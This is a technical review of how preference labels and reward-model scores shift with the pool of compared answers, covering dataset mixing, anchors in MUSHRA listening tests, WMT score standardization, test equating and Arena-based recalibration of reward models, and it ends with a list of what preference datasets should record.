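Written guidelines may help keep the meaning of preference labels consistent. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference instructions, annotators should choose "much better" if one answer is correct and the other isn't, and "slightly better" only if the two are equally correct and follow instructions equally well. These criteria depend on the two answers being compared rather than the rest of the pool, although annotators still have to use judgment about clarity and formatting.

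Wang and colleagues also object that the margin can penalise a correct prediction. If the model puts the better answer 1 point ahead and the margin is 3, the loss is 2.13. A pair in the wrong order by 1 point, with a margin of 1, has exactly the same loss. They propose multiplying the ordinary loss by m instead:

−m × log σ(r_c − r_r).

A "much better" pair then counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. In the example with 100 people, the fitted gap stays at 1, because m multiplies the labels for A and for B equally. But a pool with more strong labels gets more influence over the model, so this loss doesn't entirely remove the pool's effect.

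Reward models trained from the same language model scored 92.7 on RewardBench with the multiplied loss and 91.5 with either the plain loss or the margin loss. Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate and the final version of each model partly by its RewardBench score, so a difference of about one point deserves some caution. All the labels came from one dataset with one set of guidelines, so the result doesn't show which loss works best when several datasets are mixed.

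The same dataset allows a fair comparison of ratings and preferences, because annotators gave both for every pair. The strength of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. The best reward model trained on ratings scored 93.0, about the same as the best one trained only on preferences (92.7).

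The format seems to matter little when the answers and the annotators are the same. But the 0.90 correlation doesn't rule out pool effects in either format. The annotators gave both kinds of label in a single sitting, and the correlation comes from averages that exclude outlying annotations. When Dsouza and Kovatchev put the two formats in separate sessions, the same student's labels matched only 60% of the time.

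### Accuracy holds while calibration slips

The most direct evidence on mixing comes from Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*. They used five preference datasets: the helpful and harmless halves of HH-RLHF, chatbot conversations from OpenAssistant, answers to questions from WebGPT, and summaries of Reddit posts. They resampled each dataset to 40,000 comparisons, then trained a separate reward model on each and another on all five together.

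To measure calibration, they sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct predictions, and averaged the differences. For example, if a group's average confidence is 80% and 73% of its predictions are correct, its error is 0.07.

| Base model | Accuracy, specialists | Accuracy, mixed | Calibration error, specialists | Calibration error, mixed |
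| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1.4B | 65.5% | 62.4% | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 66.1% | 64.0% | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| Llama 2 7B | 69.3% | 70.1% | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.5% | 70.9% | 0.028 | 0.056 |

Mixing datasets lowered accuracy by 2 or 3 points in the small models and by almost nothing in the large ones. Calibration got worse at every size. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a larger reward model can reduce the effects of mixing. This holds for accuracy, but the 13B model's calibration error still doubled.

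The example with two scales predicts this pattern, but other causes could also produce it. The mixed models were probably trained on about five times as many comparisons as each specialist, and longer training can make a model overconfident. Zeng and colleagues attribute the pattern to extreme scores, but among the test pairs with unusually large score gaps, the gaps were smaller on average in the mixed Pythia models than in the specialists. This fits better with a compromise scale, which would be too wide for some datasets and too narrow for others. The five datasets also differ in task, prompts and annotators, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of quality range.

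Averaging the five specialists' scores worked badly, with accuracy falling to 58.2% for Llama 2 7B. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that the datasets contain conflicting preferences. Unequal scales could also contribute, because a specialist with widely spread scores has more influence on a plain average. Each specialist was also scoring material that it had never trained on.

To improve calibration, Zeng and colleagues adjusted how much each dataset counted in every training step. For Llama 2 7B, the calibration error fell from 0.057 to 0.046 at about the same accuracy. They then used each reward model to pick the best of four chatbot answers and trained a chatbot on its picks. GPT-4 preferred the chatbot trained with the adjusted reward model in 45% of comparisons and the other chatbot in 32%.

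They credit the better calibration for the improvement, but choosing the best of four answers to one prompt depends only on how the model ranks them. Stretching or shrinking all the scores would leave the same answer on top. The adjusted model must therefore have ranked some answers differently, and its calibration can't be the direct cause.

Weighting can also help when the judges differ. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, combined 45,000 human votes from Arena with 110,000 labels that the language model Gemini 3 Flash gave to other Arena pairs. When every label counted equally, a model trained on the mixture predicted expert preferences no better than one trained on the human votes alone. They then learned a weight for each example by calculating how a small change in that weight would alter the trained model's loss on a trusted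 set of labels. With these weights, the model trained on the mixture predicted expert preferences better than models trained on only the human or only the machine labels.

Such weights favour the labels that best match the trusted set. In the example with two scales, they could move the fitted gap from 1.42 towards 1 or 2, but no weights can make one gap right for both datasets.

Driss and colleagues also tested a use of reward scores that does depend on their level. They ranked chatbots by their average score over all their answers and compared this ranking with the one from human votes. The rank correlation was 0.54 with ordinary training and 0.63 with weights chosen for this purpose. When they repeated the comparison with nine different selections of chatbots, the median correlations were 0.83 and 0.95.

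Arbitrary offsets between prompts would add noise to such averages, and bias them if some chatbots got more of the high-scoring prompts. But the reward model had only half a billion parameters, so ordinary errors may explain much of the mismatch.

### When one judge labels both pools

Mixing can be useful even if it doesn't improve the scale. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They compared training on pairs of answers written by the chatbot, on pairs from an outside dataset, and on an equal mixture of the two, with the same number of pairs in each case. The table shows how often a language model judge preferred the trained chatbot's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, after a correction for length.

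| Chatbot and outside dataset | Own answers | Outside answers | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 27.3% | 27.9% | 29.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 15.2% | 14.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 | 25.1% | 24.8% | 29.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 15.3% | 14.7% | 21.1% |

In the UltraFeedback experiments, an equal mix of Llama's own answers and outside answers worked better than any other ratio tested. Training Llama on its own answers helped more with mathematics and coding, by 6 and 7 points, while training on outside answers helped more with creative writing and recommendations, by about 3 points each.

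A fixed reward model labelled the UltraFeedback pairs, as in the simulations by Wolf and colleagues. A change of standard therefore can't explain the benefit, which must come from the variety of answers. Human raters might also apply a different standard to each source. DPO compares answers only within a prompt, so it doesn't need the offset between prompts.

Quality range also matters when developers choose which answers to pair. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had four chatbots write 200 answers to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they picked seven answers: the best, the worst, the one nearest the mean score, and those nearest to one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. Seven answers make 21 possible pairs, so they built a dataset for each type of pair and trained each chatbot on every dataset, for a total of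 84 runs.

Pairing an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two below was the most reliable choice. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best answer with the worst. Pairing answers two standard deviations and one standard deviation above the mean gave 34.6%. With gaps this small, the training loss hardly fell, which suggests that the model couldn't learn what made the chosen answer better. The best-worst pairs had the lowest training loss but not the best results, which Xiao and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting.

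The experiment measured position in standard deviations for each prompt, so the reward model's offset and scale made no difference. Adding 10 to every score or doubling them all would have selected the same answers. But the absolute gap depends on the pool. If a chatbot improves until its answers vary half as much in quality, four standard deviations cover half as much quality. The experiment doesn't show whether the ideal gap is a fixed amount of quality or a fixed share of the pool's spread.

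### What benchmark scores leave out

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest case for simply combining datasets. The researchers gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and trained eight reward models with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks they used. It averaged 85.8, against 73.8 for the best earlier model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters.

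In a test on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting model. After curation, 290,000 pairs were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

The curation brought the sources closer to one standard. Human annotators checked a small set of pairs with search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. For the rest, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model only on human-checked labels and dropped pairs whose labels contradicted its predictions. They also reversed the labels on many of the discarded pairs and trained on those too, which raised the average to 88.6.

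The result shows that one model can learn the direction of preferences from many pools after filtering removes most of the contradictions, but not that it can learn the scale of those preferences. If 73 of 100 people prefer A to B and a filter removes the 27 dissenting labels, the remaining labels are unanimous, and training will keep widening the gap between the scores of A and B. Such filtering can raise accuracy while harming calibration.

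Liu and colleagues avoided absolute ratings because they considered it impractical to hold human and machine annotators to a shared standard, even though other researchers had found such ratings more effective. Their success therefore doesn't depend on the scores having a common level.

The benchmarks would not show whether they do, either. Most of the tests ask which answer to a prompt has the highest score. For each prompt, a developer could multiply the winning model's scores by any positive number and add any constant without changing its accuracy on those tests. But the constants would change which answers a developer keeps when filtering a whole collection by score, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski noted. *RewardBench 2* also sets requirements for the size of score gaps. Multiplying by different numbers for different prompts could violate them, but an added constant cancels out of the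 gaps.

Benchmarks can also reward agreement with a particular judge. Wang and colleagues compared their best model with an earlier Skywork model on the hardest chat questions in RewardBench. The two scored within 2.2 points of each other on questions labeled by humans, but the Skywork model was 11 to 19 points ahead on those labeled by GPT-4, probably because its training data included GPT-4's judgments. High scores on several benchmarks may partly reflect judges shared by the training and test data. Liu and colleagues found that as scores on the original RewardBench rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on other benchmarks didn't consistently improve.

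Testing whether a reward model scores different pools on a common scale would require people to compare answers across pools. If the model gives a 2022 answer 3 points and a 2026 answer to the same prompt 4 points, people who see both should choose the newer one about 73% of the time. They should also choose the higher-scored answer about 73% of the time when two answers from the same year, 2022 or 2026, differ by one point.

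## Trials of remedies: anchors, shared items and recalibration

Most trials of remedies for pool effects come from audio and machine translation, where people rated machine output long before chatbots existed. When ratings depend on the other items in the pool, as Cooper and Yamagishi found, the usual advice is to add anchors, which are fixed items of known quality that every rater hears.

### Anchors in listening tests

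MUSHRA, short for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor", is a standard listening test. In each trial, a listener switches between up to 12 versions of one short recording and rates each on a slider from 0 (the bottom of "bad") to 100 (the top of "excellent"). One version is the untouched original, hidden among the others, so at least one rating should be 100. Two more are anchors, which are copies of the original with everything above 3.5 kHz removed for the low anchor and above 7 kHz for the middle one.

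The ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), which defines the test, warns that listeners also compare each version with the others in the trial. The pool could therefore still affect the scores. Zieliński (2015) measured this effect in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*. He made two sets of 11 versions of a jazz-rock recording by removing the high frequencies above various cutoffs. Both sets contained the original, the two anchors and the same three other versions. The remaining five were fairly good in one set and poor in the other. Separate groups, totalling 120 inexperienced listeners, rated the two sets.

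The original stayed at the top of the scale and the low anchor at the bottom, but the middle anchor scored 27.3 points higher among the poor versions than among the good ones. Range-frequency theory predicts almost the same shift, 25 points, if range and frequency have equal weight. The anchor's range value doesn't change because both sets have the same endpoints, but its frequency value rises from 0.2 to 0.7 because it ranks third from the bottom in the good set and eighth from the bottom in the poor one.

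Zieliński excluded 16 of the 60 people who heard the good set and only 5 of the other 60, mostly for failing to spot the original. This may have left the groups imperfectly matched, but that could hardly explain a 27-point gap. Experience may help a little, since the largest shifts in two earlier experiments he cites, both with experienced listeners, were 22 and 17 points. Replacing the row of sliders with a single slider did not help. In *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests* (2025), Balyka and Zielinski again used two skewed sets, with more than 120 listeners, and found that the spacing of the items distorted the scale more than the printed quality labels did.

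The anchor's quality also has to stay constant. *How Much Is the Use of a Rating Scale by a Listener* (Schinkel-Bielefeld and Leschanowsky, 2015) found that when an anchor's quality changed, listeners shifted their ratings by up to 60% of the change. It concludes that even a 5-point variation in the anchor makes it hard to compare tests. This would be a problem for chatbot answers, because every prompt needs its own anchor text and some will be better than others.

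Anchors are more dependable for detecting a shift than for preventing one. For *ODAQ* (2024), Torcoli, Wu and colleagues had 26 expert listeners in Germany and the United States rate the same recordings with the same anchors. The listeners in the United States scored the anchors about 6 to 12 points higher, perhaps because the two groups understood the quality labels differently. But the groups agreed almost perfectly on one kind of distortion, so subtracting a constant from all the American scores would have introduced an error for that distortion.

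### Rating one system at a time

If the other items in a trial cause the shift, a test could leave them out. In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) had listeners rate one speech system at a time next to a fixed anchor and reference.

Range-frequency theory suggests why this should work. In a pool of three, an answer between the anchor and the reference always ranks second, so its frequency value is always 0.5. Its rating can change only with its position between the two fixed items. With an anchor of quality 0 and a reference of quality 100, an answer of quality 70 gets 3.4 on a five-point scale and an answer of quality 80 gets 3.6, whichever pools they came from. In the earlier example, by contrast, the answer of quality 70 could outscore the one of quality 80.

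Lechler and Balić compared the new test with standard MUSHRA on codecs, programs that compress speech. They collected at least six ratings for each of 100 recordings, then rescaled the new scores so that the anchor and the reference matched their scores in the standard test. The anchors were recordings compressed with the Opus codec, which gives better quality at higher bit rates.

| Systems | Anchor | Largest gap between the two tests, out of 100 |
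| --- | --- | --- |
| Three versions of Opus, wide quality range | Opus, 6 kbps | 3.38 |
| Four internal codecs, narrower range | Opus, 9 kbps | 0.53 |
| Four high-quality codecs | Opus, 6 kbps | 1.4, leaving out one codec |

In the narrower range, both tests also found a significant difference between two similar codecs that ordinary five-point ratings missed.

Lechler and Balić treat standard MUSHRA as the ground truth, which makes the close agreement hard to interpret. Zieliński's results show that standard scores depend on the pool, so a test free of pool effects should disagree with the standard one when the pool is lopsided. A more direct trial would change the other systems in the standard test and check that only the standard scores moved.

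Stablecodec is the codec missing from the table's last row. In the one-at-a-time test with the 6 kbps anchor, listeners scored it below another codec, ESC, and a repeat of the test gave the same result. Stablecodec scored higher than ESC with the 9 kbps anchor, and in the standard test with either anchor. Lechler and Balić suspect that the particular flaws of the low anchor caused the reversal, but listeners who gave ordinary ratings without an explicit anchor also scored Stablecodec lower, possibly because they too heard a 6 kbps Opus clip, as a quality check. If an anchor draws attention to one kind of flaw, it can change how raters weigh different qualities. Scores collected with a fixed anchor would then be repeatable but still biased by the choice of anchor.

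An original recording is a natural upper limit on quality, but a chatbot may write a better answer than any reference the developer has. Lechler and Balić also recommend anchors that closely bound the expected quality range. Developers who follow that advice must change the anchors as models improve, after which new scores are not directly comparable with old ones.

### Standardizing each rater's scores

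Machine-translation researchers have tried to correct the scores afterwards. At WMT, an annual conference with a translation competition, annotators rated translations from 0 to 100. Some annotators are stricter than others, so the organisers converted each score x into a standardized score:

z = (x − the rater's mean) / the rater's standard deviation.

If two raters score the same translations and one is always 10 points harsher, this removes the difference. But when raters see different translations, it can create pool dependence where there was none. Take a perfectly absolute rater, who always scores an answer at its true quality:

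| Pool | Mean | Standard deviation | z for quality 70 | z for quality 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 28.3 | +0.71 | – |
| 60, 65, 70, 80, 90 | 73 | 10.8 | −0.28 | +0.65 |

The rater gave the answer of quality 70 the same score in both pools, but its standardized score is almost one standard deviation lower in the strong pool. After standardization, the answer of quality 80 in the strong pool also scores below the answer of quality 70 in the weak pool.

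Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, looked for this problem in real competition data from 2018 to 2020. She removed one or more entrants, restandardized the remaining scores and checked whether the order of the other systems changed. Removing an entrant does not change the others' raw averages, so any change in order comes from the standardization. The table separates competitions in which nearly every batch of translations covered every system from those in which annotators rated whole documents and a batch covered only some systems.

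| Removed from the data | Rankings that changed, batches with nearly all systems | Rankings that changed, batches with only some systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Best system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |
| Worst system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |

Many of these changes swapped systems too close to separate statistically, but some did not. In the 2020 English–German competition, Knowles kept the human translations but lowered their scores by various amounts. Depending on the amount, one system was significantly worse than another, significantly better, or tied with it.

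Balanced batches solve much of the problem within one competition. The company evaluations in *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) also balance their batches, but don't standardize the ratings. Each annotator rates the same number of sentences from every system, so a harsh annotator lowers all the averages alike.

Neither approach makes scores comparable across years. If every system improves by 10 points and raters' scores reflect the full improvement, each rater's mean also rises by 10 points and the standardized scores stay the same. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) points out that WMT evaluations are meant to rank systems, not to measure absolute quality. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues had already found in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (2014) that the relative judgments of earlier competitions made progress hard to track,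 and ran a large crowdsourcing experiment to estimate it. Standardizing is still common, for example in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025).

Knowles suggests having all annotators rate the same calibration batch, then using each annotator's mean and standard deviation on that batch to convert the rest of their scores. If the weak pool were the calibration batch, the absolute rater's 70 would become +0.71 and the 80 would become +1.06 in any later pool. But Knowles warns that annotators may use the scale differently once the mix of translations changes, and then the conversion no longer fits.

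### Re-rating old answers beside new ones

Exam boards face a similar problem when two groups of students take different versions of a test. If the second group scores higher, its students may be better or its questions easier. Test equating separates these explanations by including some of the same questions in both versions. The groups' results on the shared questions show how the students differ, and any remaining difference in scores reflects the difficulty of the other questions.

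With preference data, the old answers play the part of the shared questions. Suppose raters scored the weak pool in 2022. In 2026, the developer mixes two of those answers, of quality 70 and 90, with three new ones of quality 60, 65 and 80, which recreates the strong pool. The raters follow range-frequency theory, so the old answers get 2.67 and 5.00 this time, where they used to get 4.00 and 5.00. The straight line that maps the new ratings onto the old ones is

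rating on the 2022 scale = 0.43 × (2026 rating) + 2.86.

| Quality | 2022 rating | 2026 rating | Converted to the 2022 scale | Correct value on the 2022 scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 (new) | – | 1.00 | 3.29 | 3.50 |
| 65 (new) | – | 1.83 | 3.64 | 3.75 |
| 70 (shared) | 4.00 | 2.67 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 80 (new) | – | 3.83 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 90 (shared) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Interpolating between the 2022 ratings gives the correct values. Before the conversion, the new answer of quality 80 appeared worse than the old one of quality 70. The conversion corrects the order, and the largest error is then about a fifth of a point. The errors occur below the lowest shared answer, where the line extrapolates.

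A straight line fits any two shared answers exactly, so it takes at least a third to show that the scale has changed nonlinearly. In Zieliński's experiment, the original and the low anchor scored about the same in both sets, so a line fitted to those two would have barely changed the scores and left the middle anchor 27 points off. A developer therefore needs shared answers across the quality range, and may need to fit a curve instead of a line.

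Including shared answers adds little rating work. Suppose three people rate each of 50 shared answers in both years, which adds only 150 ratings to the 2026 round. If single ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average shift has a standard error of √(2/150), or about 0.12 points. A real study would be less precise if the same few people supplied all the ratings.

Equating assumes that whatever changed the ratings of the shared answers changed the other ratings in the same way. But an answer about current events may score lower in 2026 because it is out of date, even if the raters' standards haven't changed. Testing organisations drop shared questions whose results shift differently from the rest. A developer could do the same with shared answers, but would have trouble if all the old answers shared a style that people had come to dislike.

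Pairwise choices between old and new answers can also determine the offset between two pools' scores, which new comparisons among the current model's answers cannot do. A point may still represent different amounts of quality within and across pools, since Arena votes on closely related models were more decisive than votes on unrelated ones. If the comparisons within each pool are between near-copies and those across pools are not, a one-point gap within a pool represents a smaller difference in quality than a one-point gap across pools.

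### Recalibrating reward models with Arena scores

Developers can also correct a reward model without collecting new labels. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *CHARM* that reward models overrate some chatbots compared with the votes in Chatbot Arena. For example, reward models sometimes scored Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preference data, higher than much stronger models.

Their correction starts with an overrated chatbot O and a reference chatbot R, both of which answer the same 20,000 prompts.

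1. The Arena scores give a target win rate, P(O) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400)). Equal scores give 50%, and a 100-point lead for O gives 64%.
2. The reward model's own win rate for O is the average of σ(s_O − s_R) over all prompts, where s is the reward score and σ is the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. A computer searches for one number, Δ, that brings this average to the target when added to all of O's scores.
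4. The answer with the higher score after the correction becomes the chosen one, and the reward model trains on these new pairs.

Suppose the reward model scores chatbot O above chatbot R by 3, 2 and 1 points on three prompts and below it by 1 on a fourth. This gives O a win rate of 71%. If the two chatbots have equal Arena scores, the win rate should be 50%, which requires a Δ of about −1.34. Adding Δ changes O's leads to 1.66, 0.66, −0.34 and −2.34, so the label on the third prompt switches from O to R.

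Zhu and colleagues applied this to five reward models and tested them on RM-Bench, where a reward model must pick the better of two answers that often differ only subtly. As a control, they trained each reward model on the same pairs without the correction. The mismatch in the table is the gap between the reward model's win rate and the target, divided by the larger of P(O) and 1 − P(O).

| Reward model | Mismatch | Original accuracy | Trained without correction | Trained with correction |
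| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork | 0.639 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

The correction added about 0.6 points on average over the control. Skywork gained most, rising from 68.7 to 73.9 on chat questions, while BTRM, which had little mismatch to correct, scored slightly lower than before. The corrected Skywork model also agreed better with Arena on two chatbots not used in the correction. When Zhu and colleagues used each version of Skywork to train a chatbot, the share of instructions the chatbot followed rose from 72.1% to 74.5% with the corrected version and to 72.3% with the original.

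A single offset per chatbot lowers the scores of O's excellent answers as much as those of its overrated ones. Emojis were 2.4 times as common in chosen answers as in rejected ones before the correction and 0.6 times as common afterwards, so the reward model may have learned to penalize a habit of one chatbot. Separate offsets for six types of prompt worked better, scoring 72.3 on RM-Bench against 71.4 for a single offset in the same comparison. An offset also shifts scores without rescaling them, so the average win rate can match the target while individual gaps are too wide or too narrow.

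The more basic objection is that Arena scores are relative to a changing pool of models. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the leaderboard keeps moving but say this doesn't affect their conclusions. They are probably right about their main pair, Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO and GPT-4o mini. The formula uses only the difference between two Arena scores, so a drift in the whole scale cancels out, and Bakshi and colleagues found that such differences predict votes between unrelated models well. But votes between related models are more lopsided than their scores imply. Zhu and colleagues also calibrated Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO against Gemma-2-9b-it, the model its developers started from, and the target for that pair was probably too close to 50%.

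The target also depends on Arena's prompts and voters, which may differ from those a developer cares about. Still, Arena has votes on models from 2023 onwards, linked through shared opponents, so it can connect generations of chatbots that no single preference dataset compares.

### What a dataset should record

Each remedy requires information that a table of prompts, answers and labels does not contain. A developer who wants to keep preference data usable should record:

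- **A lasting, anonymous code for each rater.** One of WMT's annotation platforms stored only a code for each batch, so the organisers had to standardize by batch instead of by person.
- **Everything the rater saw, in order.** This includes the other answers on the screen, the time of each label, and any feedback. Without it, nobody can work out which pool a rating was relative to.
- **The raw labels.** Averages and standardized scores hide the original scale, and filtering out ties or disagreements changes how decisive the labels appear.
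- **Where each answer came from.** The model's name and version are the minimum. Reweighting old data also needs the probability the model gave to each answer.
- **The exact guidelines, with dates.** Otherwise a change in the instructions looks like a change in the raters.
- **The full text of anchors and shared answers.** The ITU asks testers who use non-standard anchors to describe them well enough for others to reproduce them.
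- **Some repeated labels from the same period.** If raters in 2026 disagree with 20% of the choices from 2022, that means little until the developer knows how often raters in 2022 disagreed with themselves.

Without these records, a developer can still have people relabel a sample of old answers beside new ones. This estimates the total shift in the labels, but not how much of it came from changes in the pool, the guidelines or the raters.
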